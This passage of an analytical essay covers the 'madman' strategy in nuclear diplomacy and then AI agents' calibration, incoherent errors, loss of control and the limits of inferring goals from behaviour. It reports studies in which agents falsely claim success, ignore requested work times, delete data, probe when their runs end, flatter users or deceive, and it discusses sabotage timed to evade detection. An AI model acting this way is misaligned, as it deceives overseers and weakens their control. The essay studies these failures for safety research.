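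The threat had some planning behind it. The Harvard Crimson's *Haiphong, Kissinger, and William Colby* (1974) relays an account by Kissinger's former assistant Roger Morris that Kissinger asked his staff in September 1969 for full plans for a "savage" blow against North Vietnam. Nixon decided against the attack that autumn, but he still wanted Moscow to fear one and to press its North Vietnamese ally for concessions.

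From 13 October until the end of the month, American forces around the world were on a raised nuclear alert, presented as a readiness test. The White House wanted Soviet intelligence, but not the American public, to notice, and it didn't tell the commanders who carried out the orders what they were for. Towards the end, eighteen B-52 bombers carrying thermonuclear weapons flew patterns near the Soviet border over three days. Nixon wanted to seem barely under control, but his forces were following his orders. The extra flights did make an accident more likely, so he was also making a threat that left something to chance, whether or not he saw it that way.

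How the Soviet leaders interpreted the alert is much less clear. The ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, asked to see Nixon while it was under way, and Haldeman's diary shows that the White House took the request as a sign that its signals were working. But Dobrynin brought Moscow's agreement to open talks on limiting nuclear arms. After the meeting on 20 October, he reported home that Nixon seemed unable to control his emotions about Vietnam. His report suggests that Nixon's performance partly convinced him, though his impression came from the conversation and not from the bombers.

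The political scientist Scott Sagan and the historian Jeremi Suri, who reconstructed the alert in 2003, judged it ineffective and dangerous, and believed that the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev did not understand what Nixon was trying to tell him. North Vietnam made no concessions. Latham (2026), in *Trump’s erratic, chaotic shifts in strategy follow a long tradition*, is more favorable and says that the alert appeared to reinforce Soviet caution. He gives no evidence for this, and the Soviet leaders were already cautious about nuclear war before the alert. Drezner quotes a Soviet official who said that "Mr. Nixon used to exaggerate his intentions regularly", which suggests that the official was not frightened.

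Even the American purpose is in dispute. According to the State Department's official history, Nixon may instead have meant to deter a Soviet nuclear strike on China, after the two countries clashed along their border earlier that year. If historians with access to American files can't rule this out, Soviet analysts watching the bombers had little chance of working out that the flights were about Vietnam. Nixon also sent the bombers without the list of demands that comes with Schelling's box, so even a thoroughly alarmed Soviet leadership would not have known what would make the flights stop.

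### A doctrine of appearing out of control

American planners returned to the idea in 1995, when an advisory group at US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, wrote *Essentials of Post-Cold War Deterrence*. The advisers argued that "it hurts to portray ourselves as too fully rational and cool-headed". They thought it could be useful if some elements appeared potentially "out of control", because this would create fear and doubt in adversaries. They also wanted adversaries to believe that the United States might become irrational and vindictive if someone attacked its vital interests.

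Under the last point, an adversary that leaves those vital interests alone has nothing to fear from American vindictiveness. The advice about elements that seem out of control is harder to defend, because good behaviour can't protect an adversary from a force that might fire without orders.

The paper became public a few years later through a freedom-of-information request. An adversary who had read it would have reason to discount future signs of American disorder, because the planners had said they wanted to produce such signs. The adversary still couldn't safely ignore them, because armed forces that want to appear partly out of control may actually be so.

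### Which kinds of madness might help

A frightening leader gains nothing if the target thinks he will attack whatever it does. The earlier arithmetic assumed that yielding brings safety. If instead the leader attacks with probability p when the target resists and with probability q when it complies, the target should yield only when

(p − q) × 1,000 > 10

A leader who has a 3% chance of attacking if defied and no chance of attacking if obeyed will get what he demands. One with a 3% chance if defied and a 2.5% chance if obeyed won't, because complying lowers the target's risk by only half a percentage point. The second leader is more dangerous but less successful. Sandeep Baliga makes this point without numbers in Kellogg Insight's *Is an Unpredictable Leader Good for National Security?* (2017), where he says that a useful madman has to be accommodating when he gets what he wants, and in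 that case "he's no longer mad".

McManus classifies types of madness with this problem in mind. She asks whether a leader weighs consequences but has extreme preferences or fails to weigh them at all, and whether the madness is confined to certain issues or extends to everything he does. She expects extreme preferences about one issue to help most, because the threat is credible and the target can hope that a concession will end the matter. Outbursts that occur only when the leader is provoked may help somewhat. She expects a leader whom others see as mad in general, whether he has extreme preferences or fails to weigh consequences, to do badly, because giving in to him would not bring lasting peace.

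McManus's main example of success is Adolf Hitler's demand for the Sudetenland, the German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia, in 1938. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, called Hitler "half mad" that September, but after meeting him told the cabinet that he showed "no signs of insanity". McManus argues that British officials thought Hitler had extreme preferences and gave way because they believed, or at least hoped, that these were limited to uniting Germans. War came within a year, so Hitler's success depended on the British misjudging how far his aims went. Her other cases are Nikita Khrushchev over Berlin, Saddam Hussein, and Muammar al-Qaddafi. She chose the cases from a small pool of well-documented crises and presents them as a check on whether the theory is plausible, and four cases can show little more than that.

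### What the record of disputes shows

In a broader test, *Crazy Like a Fox?* (McManus, 2019) used news reports to measure leaders' reputations for madness and compared them with data on military disputes, which include threats and shows of force as well as fighting. An error in one variable affected all the main results, which McManus (2020) corrects.

The clearest finding is that other countries were more likely to start disputes with leaders who had strong reputations for madness, the opposite of what the madman strategy is meant to achieve. This held in nearly every variant of the analysis, including one that compared otherwise similar leaders. The pattern may be partly because leaders earn such a reputation by behaving in ways that provoke other countries, although McManus controls for recent disputes.

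The evidence on crises already under way is weaker. When a leader with a strong reputation for madness started a dispute, the target was more likely to respond with threats or force. However, such leaders started only about 14 of the 759 disputes, and the effect disappears when McManus averages reputations over five or ten years. McManus, Gerard and colleagues (2017) reported the opposite result from an early version of the research in *Trump’s foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a “Madman” advantage*. Targets responded to 43% of disputes started by "really mad" leaders and 57% of those started by sane ones. This change of direction between versions is another reason not to rely much on the result.

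A slight reputation for madness did seem to help leaders whose countries held less than about 40% of the two sides' combined military capabilities. McManus argues that a weak country poses less of a future threat, so conceding to it is less risky. Her data do not separate leaders who pretended to be mad from those who were really erratic. Erratic leaders make mistakes that a careful pretender would avoid, but a pretender who fooled everyone would appear in the data as mad.

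*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz, 2023) gives the strategy more support. In its five survey experiments, perceived madness brought limited advantages in bargaining with foreign adversaries but significant disadvantages at home that may cancel them out. Survey experiments avoid the problem of troublesome leaders attracting troublesome disputes, because the researcher decides which respondents read about a mad leader. However, respondents don't have to live with the consequences of their answers, and a description tells them what the leader is like, whereas Nixon had to convince people who had known him for decades.

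At best, then, a slight reputation for wildness may strengthen a threat that would otherwise be hard to believe, provided the reputation is limited to a single issue and the other side has a clear way to end the danger. The evidence gives little reason to want a general reputation for madness.

### When everyone knows the strategy

A leader who announces that he is only pretending to be mad gives his opponents a reason to ignore the act, whereas a defender can publish the odds behind its random patrols without losing anything. The problem is especially visible with Donald Trump, who has talked about the value of unpredictability since his first campaign. In 2017, according to an Axios report that Drezner cites, he told his trade negotiator to warn South Korea that "this guy's so crazy he could pull out any minute". As in Nixon's plan, the leader ordered a calm messenger to say that nobody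 could restrain him. South Korea did renegotiate the trade agreement, but the changes were minor.

The instruction shows that some of the wildness was deliberate, but not that all of it was. Drezner also cites Bob Woodward's report that a White House aide spent a third of his time talking Trump out of impulsive ideas. A leader can exaggerate real impulsiveness, and foreign governments then have to judge each threat separately.

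Drezner expected the approach to fail in Trump's second term because most foreign leaders already knew it from his first term and would doubt that he would keep his side of a bargain. Latham, writing in January 2026, thought this prediction had largely come true because Trump had so often made extreme threats and then backed down that his unpredictability had become predictable. In Latham's account, pressure on Iran, including military strikes, had no clear limit, and threats over Greenland strained NATO without making anyone comply.

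Latham argues that Nixon had three advantages that Trump lacks: slow and narrow channels of information, a cautious opponent, and a government that normally looked orderly. The third is the most convincing, because erratic behaviour carries more information when it is rare. The other two are harder to assess, since Nixon's act brought no clear success even with them. Latham doesn't show how a steadier president would have done over Iran or Greenland, so his examples are better evidence that the approach failed than that it made things worse.

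Drezner still sees a use for limited uncertainty, such as the United States' refusal to say whether it would defend Taiwan. That policy works without anyone pretending to be irrational, and American officials can admit to it openly. But he fears that a leader who relies on seeming mad, and whom nobody believes, can prove it only by carrying out one of his wildest threats.

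## What miscalibration and loss of control look like

An agent that takes a large risk may be pretending to be irrational, or it may believe the risk is small. If the agent states its estimated chance of success before each attempt, an observer can measure how far off its estimates are by comparing them with how often it succeeds.

### Calibration and the Brier score

An agent is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often things happen. For example, it should complete about 90% of the tasks it gives a 90% chance of success. The hypothetical agent in this table forecasts its own success on 100 tasks.

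| Stated chance of success | Tasks | Successes | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 60% | 30 | 12 | 40% |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 20% |

The agent is right about the tasks it expects to fail and overconfident about the rest. The Brier score turns the whole record into one number, the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% adds 0.01 if the task succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The agent in the table scores 0.281, and it would have scored 0.224 if it had stated the actual success rates. It would even have done better by saying 46%, its overall success rate, every time, which scores 0.248.

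An agent can't improve its expected Brier score by exaggerating. If the true probability is p and the agent states c, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (c − p)², which is lowest (best) when c equals p.

An agent that succeeds on 46% of its tasks and forecasts a 46% chance of success every time is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't separate easy tasks from hopeless ones. Researchers measure that ability with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

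### Why overconfidence looks like recklessness

Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent in the table and failure is worth -4. An attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 80%. On the tasks it rates at 90%, the agent expects to gain 0.5 per attempt, but it succeeds only 60% of the time and so loses 1 per attempt on average. The agent would turn these tasks down if it knew the real odds, but an observer who does know them may conclude from its repeated attempts that it doesn't mind failing.

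In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered a language model nine programming contracts, one after another, in each of 512 trials. The model earned $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. They picked contracts so that the model could complete about half of them. Every model overestimated its chances of success, but its decisions were roughly rational given those estimates.

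GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates as its failures accumulated, and it roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became only slightly less confident, but it was also risk-averse, so by the fifth contract it was accepting only about half of the offers and making money. The experiment relies on the models' self-reported confidence, and the researchers had to switch off hidden reasoning to get those estimates in advance. However, the estimates predicted the models' decisions well, which suggests that they were meaningful.

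### How well AI agents predict their own success

The gap between forecast and result can be very large on long tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. A separate copy of each model then reviewed the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct. The average estimate for GPT-5.2-Codex was 73%, but it succeeded on 35% of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77% and its success rate was 22%, while Claude Opus 4.5's were 61% and 27%.

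Seeing the finished work didn't help the reviewers tell good work from bad. Their AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, slightly worse than when they had seen only the task, though the difference was too small to be sure of. Claude's estimates fell from 58% a quarter of the way through the work to 17% at three quarters, but they fell in successful runs as well as failing ones. Telling the reviewers to look for bugs brought their estimates closer to the truth, though for GPT it only lowered every estimate by about the same amount.

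Barkan and Black's team also gave ten models multi-step programming tasks and asked them to estimate their chance of success after every step. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident.

Web-search agents do better, at least once they have finished. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested five open models in *Last Step Matters* and found that the confidence agents stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal they tried exceeded 0.60. They attribute this to agents switching between lines of search, so that early confidence often concerns a path the agent later drops. The better final result may also reflect the type of task, since a web page can confirm an answer more directly than reading code can confirm that it works.

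Many agents express no doubt when they finish. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' reports with the state of the software they were operating. On a test built around everyday apps, false claims of success made up 75.8% of the failures among agents that announced when they were done. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), four of six text-based agents declared completion in at least 99% of runs on tasks deliberately made harder, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. An agent that never checked its work would make the same false report as one that was lying.

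Training can correct much of this. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model according to the Brier score of its forecasts. The average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to below 12, and the model did not get worse at the tasks. The trained agent could recognise from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task.

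### Errors that depend on the stakes

Even an agent with accurate estimates can slip when it chooses. In 1995 the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey built such slips into game theory with a model called quantal response. The agent usually picks the better action, and its errors become rarer as they become costlier. In the common logit form, an agent with two options picks the worse one with probability

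1 / (1 + e^(λ × gap))

where the gap is the difference between the two payoffs and λ is the agent's sensitivity to it. With a sensitivity of 1, the agent makes the wrong choice 27% of the time when the gap is 1, but only 5% of the time when the gap is 3. With a sensitivity of zero it tosses a coin whatever the stakes.

Higher stakes don't protect a miscalibrated agent in the same way, because it acts on its own estimate of the gap. If holding back is actually better by 3 but the agent thinks attacking is better by 3, it will attack 95% of the time. A fault like Deep Blue's timing bug doesn't follow the rule either, because its cause was unrelated to how much the move mattered.

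Slips can also produce a strong pattern when both players make them, because each player's errors change the other's payoffs. If both players in Goeree and Holt's Top-and-Bottom game follow the logit rule with a sensitivity of 1 and the prize is 8, Row plays Top about 84% of the time instead of half the time, and Column plays Left about a third of the time instead of an eighth. Noise alone can therefore make Row favour the bigger prize, as Goeree and Holt's human subjects did.

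### The Hot Mess study

If an observer repeats the same situation many times, a fixed misjudgement should produce similar failures each time, while slips should produce different ones. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this difference to ask whether very capable AI will fail by steadily pursuing a goal that nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" (Sohl-Dickstein, 2023) whose actions serve no goal.

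The study splits a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

with both quantities added up over all the questions. Suppose the right answer is 100 and a model says 84 half the time and 96 the other half. Its average answer is 90, so the squared bias is 100. The variance is 36, which makes the error-incoherence 36/136, or 26%. A model that always says 90 has an error-incoherence of zero. One that says 90 and 110 equally often has an error-incoherence of 100%, though it misses by 10 every time as well.

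The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming problems from SWE-bench, and questions about AI safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals. The researchers generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the multiple-choice questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples and collected three answers with each set.

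The main multiple-choice results use Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, instead of squared distances. A version based on the Brier score gave the same broad conclusions. The programming data show which automated checks each attempt passed.

The most consistent finding is that errors became more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared answers to the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. Accuracy was similar in the two groups, but errors were considerably more incoherent in the group with more reasoning.

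Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, although that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As those models grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

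When the team averaged groups of up to 32 answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. In the example above, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 36 to 9 and the error-incoherence from 26% to 8%, but the average would still be 90. Averaging is of little use for actions in the world, such as deleting a database, because an agent usually can't repeat them and average the results.

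Newer models still vary a lot between attempts. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) had each model try the same programming tasks five times and scored each attempt out of 100. The typical spread within a task was 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. Yet Fable's overall score was the most stable across full runs of the benchmark, because its good and bad attempts cancelled out across tasks. Comparing only overall scores would therefore have made Fable look like the most consistent model.

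### Criticism and replies

Within days of publication, a blogger writing as RobertM made the sharpest criticism of the study in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He pointed out that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can be close to 100% in a model that rarely errs. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything would count as highly coherent. He also thought that most of the experiments showed larger models becoming more coherent or staying the same, and that the study drew conclusions about future superintelligence that its results couldn't support.

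*Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* criticises *The Hot Mess of AI*, and two of the study's authors replied in the comments. One conceded that "coherence" was a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. The paper now uses "error-incoherence", though its conference listing keeps the older term. The other apologised for a sloppy blog post about the study but defended the paper. He argued that companies work hard to reduce their models' total error, while the study examines what the remaining errors look like. He also said that intelligence and incoherence were positively linked in two of three settings.

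That count is weaker evidence than it sounds. The two settings are the small imitation models and a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, well-known humans and organisations by intelligence and coherence. Only the third setting, where results were mixed, measured how the errors of working language models change with size. RobertM's criticism about scale is well founded, but his objections mostly don't affect the finding about longer reasoning, and he accepted that the paper could have reported that finding honestly.

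Another critic questioned what causes the link between longer reasoning and more varied answers. Some questions may have only one answer that a short argument can make plausible, but several that a long argument can. Longer reasoning would then come with more varied answers even if nothing went wrong inside the model. Comparing answers to the same question doesn't rule this out.

*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but objects to treating incoherence as a single fault. A model may lose track of an instruction it read much earlier, never look for a danger it could easily have discovered, or have the wrong values for the situation. The post predicts that forgotten instructions cause most of the incoherence in long tasks. It suggests testing this by repeating the instruction just before the decision, but doesn't report running the test.

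### What error-incoherence cannot separate

Hägele and colleagues measured how consistent errors are, not whether anyone intended them. If an outcome is simply right or wrong and the agent gets it right in a share s of its attempts, the squared bias is (1 − s)² and the variance is s(1 − s). These add up to a total error of 1 − s, so the error-incoherence, which is the variance's share of that total, is s.

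A penalty kicker who follows the equilibrium strategy shoots to his natural side 61.5% of the time. An analyst who treated the natural side as the right answer would find an error-incoherence of 61.5%, even though the kicker is making no mistake. A confused kicker who chose at random in the same proportions would have the same error-incoherence.

One of the authors replied to RobertM that a deceptive AI would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. That is true only of a deceiver that acts the same way every time. A model that sabotaged one run in ten to avoid detection and worked properly in the rest would have an error-incoherence of 90%.

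The table sets out the four possibilities. It is an inference from the definitions, not a result of the study.

| | Deliberate | Unintended |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly variance | A kicker mixes sides, or a saboteur strikes in one run out of ten | An agent slips at random between two close options |
| Mostly bias | An agent pursues the same unwanted goal every time | An overconfident agent takes the same losing bet every time |

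An observer can use error-incoherence to decide which row a case belongs in. The columns separate cases by intent, so choosing between them requires other evidence about why the agent varies or keeps making the same choice.

### When commands, feedback or limits fail

An operator can lose control of an agent when the operator's commands don't change what the agent does, when the feedback gives a false picture of it, or when the limits don't stop it.

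*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) documents a harmless case of a command that fails. In the study, AI agents were told how long to work on each of 222 tasks, from about a minute to 60 hours. Claude Fable 5.1 finished within 5% of the requested time in only 4% of its runs, compared with 63% for GPT-6 Astra. When asked to work 16 times longer on the same task, Astra worked 12.1 times longer but Fable only 1.9 times longer. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the requested time. It adjusted more to the request on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve.

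The agents could look up the time, so the lack of a clock doesn't explain Fable's behavior. The difference between Fable and Astra also remained when the researchers ran each model in the other's usual software. Users got much the same run from Fable whether they asked for ten minutes or two hours, so they had little control over how long it worked.

Feedback can mislead both an operator and the agent itself. Of 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, 14 included a stretch in which the agent had apparently finished and put itself to sleep. An operator who checked only the running time would have thought that Astra had worked throughout. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, researchers forged a message confirming that a shop had accepted a return, and Gemini 3.1 Pro declared the job done without checking the order.

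In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) found runs that counted as solved even though the agent had deleted data or corrupted a system along the way. They tested six leading AI models on finding the first mistake in a run, and the best one got it right less than a third of the time.

An operator can still stop an agent with an external limit when a command fails. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ended any run that reached twice the longest time they had requested for its task. This cutoff, which they hid from the agents, stopped 41 runs. Such limits may be less dependable if agents can find out where they are set. An investigation they cite describes agents, apparently from OpenAI's internal runs, that tried to find out when their runs would end.

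## Why behaviour alone does not reveal the cause

An agent's actions depend both on what it wants and on how well it judges and carries out its choices. An observer who sees only the actions can explain a strange one by revising their assumptions about either. The outcome doesn't show which explanation is right. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) notes that an AI system with the right aims can do harm by accident, and one with the wrong aims may happen to do none.

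### One shot, four explanations

Suppose a state's border force meets an intruding patrol and can withdraw, hold its position or fire, and it fires. The table gives four explanations, with each action's actual value to the state.

| Explanation | Withdraw | Hold | Fire | How the state chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It wants a fight | 0 | 1 | 2 | It takes the action with the highest value |
| It wants to avoid a fight but always defeats itself | 0 | −1 | −2 | It takes the action with the lowest value |
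| It wants nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | It fires by a fixed rule, whatever the values |
| It wants to avoid a fight but misjudges the patrol | 1 | 2 | 0 | It takes the action that looks best, and wrongly thinks firing is worth 3 because the patrol will flee |

All four predict the shot, and they will go on predicting it however often the same situation comes up.

### Why the simplest explanation need not be the true one

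Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They studied inverse reinforcement learning, a set of methods for working out an agent's goals from its behaviour. Most of these methods assume that the agent chooses well apart from random slips, and the paper examines what happens without that assumption.

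An agent can be modelled as a reward function, which gives a value to every action in every situation, and a planner, which turns those values into choices. The planner therefore contains the agent's skill, biases and false beliefs. If an observer already knew exactly what the agent would do in every situation, watching it for longer would add nothing.

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the rewards and simply produce the observed behaviour. So behaviour alone rules out no goal. If someone tries to act on the agent's behalf, then whatever they do, some goal fits all the evidence and makes their loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

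The obvious remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out. Any planner and reward function that fit the behaviour also generate it, so together they can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But a few lines of code are enough to turn a description of the behaviour into any of these three explanations:

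- The agent has no goal, and its planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- The agent gets a reward of 1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the highest immediate reward.
- The agent gets −1 for whatever it actually does and 0 for anything else, and it always takes the lowest immediate reward.

These are the general forms of the table's third, first and second rows. They are all about as simple as an explanation can be, but no sensible observer would accept any of them.

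More plausible explanations have a related problem. If we reverse every reward and change the planner to treat each reward as its opposite, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. The same actions could therefore come from a state that wants peace and blunders in a particular way, or from one that wants war and blunders in the opposite way, and preferring the simpler explanation is not a reliable way to decide between them.

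These proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, one in which the conversions are short. Somebody could design a language that gives the true explanation the shortest code, but they would have to know the truth first. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation of a person is much longer than the three above. They argue that it would have to record the exact strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers sway people's bids for chocolate more than for wine.

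That argument is weaker for some machines. Deep Blue consisted largely of a search and a rule for scoring positions, so the true explanation of its play may be close to the shortest one. Even a slightly shorter explanation could be far more probable, because in the usual version of the razor each extra bit of program halves an explanation's prior probability, so a difference of twenty bits gives odds of about a million to one. But this wouldn't help much with the reversed twin, since a programmer can write "find the lowest cost" as easily as "find the highest score".

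### Tests that an ignorant forecaster can pass

Competence looks easier to test than goals because an observer can compare an agent's forecasts with what happened. But *Asymptotic Calibration* (Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra, 1998) showed that someone who knows nothing about the weather can make well-calibrated forecasts of rain if they randomise.

Any fixed forecasting rule fails against an opponent who knows the rule and controls the weather. The opponent keeps the day dry whenever the forecast chance of rain is 50% or more and makes it rain whenever the forecast is lower, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

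*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a short proof that a forecaster can stay calibrated against any opponent by randomising. It treats forecasting as a contest, like the penalty kick, between a forecaster and a rainmaker who decides each day whether it rains. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, even a randomised one, he could announce the true probability of rain each day and would be calibrated in the long run. The minimax theorem implies that a player who may randomise loses nothing by committing to a strategy before seeing his opponent's. So some single randomised strategy must keep the forecaster calibrated against every possible rainmaker, and therefore against ordinary weather. The rainmaker may know this strategy, as long as he doesn't see each day's draw before deciding whether it rains.

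Hart also shows that N³ days are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N. That is 1,000 days for an error of 10%, and a million days, or about 2,700 years, for an error of 1%, though some methods may be faster.

The trick works on calibration but not necessarily on the full Brier score, which also depends on how well the forecasts separate rainy days from dry ones. But an observer can't tell from poor separation alone whether the forecaster is ignorant or the weather is hard to predict, though comparing several forecasters of the same events helps.

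Later researchers asked whether a better test would catch a fake expert. Lehrer's *Any Inspection is Manipulable* showed that a forecaster who knows which calibration tests he faces can pass every one that a computer could run, although no computer could then run his forecasting method. Eran Shmaya extended the result to almost any test an inspector could define, provided that the inspector sees only one expert's forecasts and the outcomes, and that a true expert always passes.

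Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, nevertheless built a test that no impostor can be sure of passing. The expert must submit a complete theory, including its predictions after events that may never happen, whereas Shmaya's inspector sees only the forecasts the expert actually makes. Seeing the whole theory gives an inspector more to check, but exposing an impostor can still take a very long time.

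Olszewski (2015), in *Calibration and Expert Testing*, calls this field "strategic hypothesis testing", because the forecaster knows the test and adapts to it. The field's results give reason to distrust good calibration in a forecaster who stands to gain from looking competent. But anyone who honestly reported the true probabilities would pass in the long run, so a long record of failure still suggests that the forecaster is badly informed or isn't reporting honestly.

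### Harmful choices that look right to the agent

A false belief may also survive because the agent's own choices keep it from seeing the evidence against it. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies a theory by the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo to AI. The agent in the paper always takes the action that looks best to it. From a limited set of possible beliefs, it adopts the one that best fits the results of its own actions.

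One model concerns sycophancy, an AI assistant's tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The assistant wants approval, and it always assumes that the approval rates for agreeing and for correcting add up to 100%. Suppose users really approve of 60% of agreements and 80% of corrections. An assistant that starts by agreeing sees 60% approval, infers that corrections would get 40%, and keeps agreeing. One that starts by correcting sees 80% approval, infers that agreement would get 20%, and keeps correcting. An observer would see opposite behaviour from two assistants with the same goal and the same users.

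If users approve of 30% of agreements and 40% of corrections, the assistant never settles on either. While it agrees, it sees 30% approval and thinks corrections would get 70%. Once it switches to correcting, it sees 40% approval and thinks agreement would get 60%, so it switches back. An observer could easily mistake this switching for a mixed strategy or a random fault, although the assistant has one steady goal and gains nothing from being hard to predict. In the model, the assistant is certain to settle on honesty only if users approve of more than half of corrections and less than half of agreements.

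The other main model deals with deception. Honesty earns 10, successful deception earns 100, and detected deception costs 100. Deception pays only if the chance of detection is below

(100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 45%

Suppose the true chance of detection is 80%, but the agent can't believe it is above 10%. The agent expects to gain 80 from each deception but loses 60 on average. Repeated detection raises its estimate only to 10%. An agent that can't believe the risk is below 50% stays honest even if nobody is checking. If the agent can believe the risk is either above or below 45%, honesty can last, but partly because the agent doesn't learn the true risk while it stays honest.

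These proofs establish that harmful behaviour can be the best choice according to the agent's own goal and beliefs, and that experience may never correct it. They assume the agent's goal and the range of beliefs it can hold. The result for the overconfident agent follows almost directly from assuming that it can't imagine a high enough risk. The paper calls such failures "structural necessities", but its proofs don't show that any real language model has beliefs restricted in this way.

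Xu and colleagues tested both models on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. In the sycophancy test, the language models switched most often when both approval rates were low, as predicted. In the deception test, the researchers set the language models' beliefs through instructions. Language models given overconfident instructions deceived nearly every time, even as detection approached certainty, while those given pessimistic instructions almost never deceived, even when the risk was zero. The language models may have just been following instructions, so the experiment is weak evidence about the beliefs that language models form in training.

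### What makes the inference possible

The agent that deceives despite an 80% chance of detection is not necessarily overconfident. It may know the risk but lose only 5 if detected. Its expected payoff from deception is then 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 5 = 16, which is more than the 10 it would get for honesty.

Changing the payoffs would distinguish the two agents. If the payoff for honesty were 50, the agent that hardly minds detection would become honest, because it expects only 16 from deceiving. The overconfident agent would go on deceiving, because it still expects 80. This inference assumes that each agent keeps the same goals and beliefs when the payoffs change, and responds sensibly to them. Without that assumption, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would still apply, because one could invent a planner to fit any response.

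*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) applies the same idea to games. An observer puts the other player in different environments to learn its rewards. The observer may not need the exact rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, if the environments differ enough, what the observer learns will carry over to a new one. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an observer can't learn the exact rewards from a single environment, even if it knows how the agent plans. For example, a bonus for entering a situation has no effect on behaviour if the agent has to give back its full value on leaving.

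Knowing what the agent knew also helps. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a full house. Only one unlikely pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat her, but he has been playing very confidently. She may want the money and have worked out that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds those two cards. The same call fits both of these opposite goals. If she had called after seeing that Bob's hand was weaker, an observer could rule out the second explanation.

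*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that an AI system's intentions are very underdetermined because observers are often uncertain about both its beliefs and its goals. The paper treats an agent acting against its own stated beliefs as the most convincing evidence of deceptive intent. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies which actions remain possible when behaviour only partly reveals an agent's beliefs about the world. An overseer may still be able to rule out the worst of these actions without learning what the agent believes.

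An observer can also consider only a few types of agent. The rivals in the chain-store game could learn from a price war because they allowed for only two types of owner, one who always fights and one who calculates. For trained AI agents, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) lists three reasons why an agent with a real aim might not take the best route to it: its training stopped too early, it has other goals as well, or its model of the environment is slightly wrong. A short list like this makes the problem manageable, but the answer will be wrong if the true type isn't on it. For example, if the observer makes the common assumption that agents make only random mistakes, an agent that makes the same mistake every time will seem to want the result.

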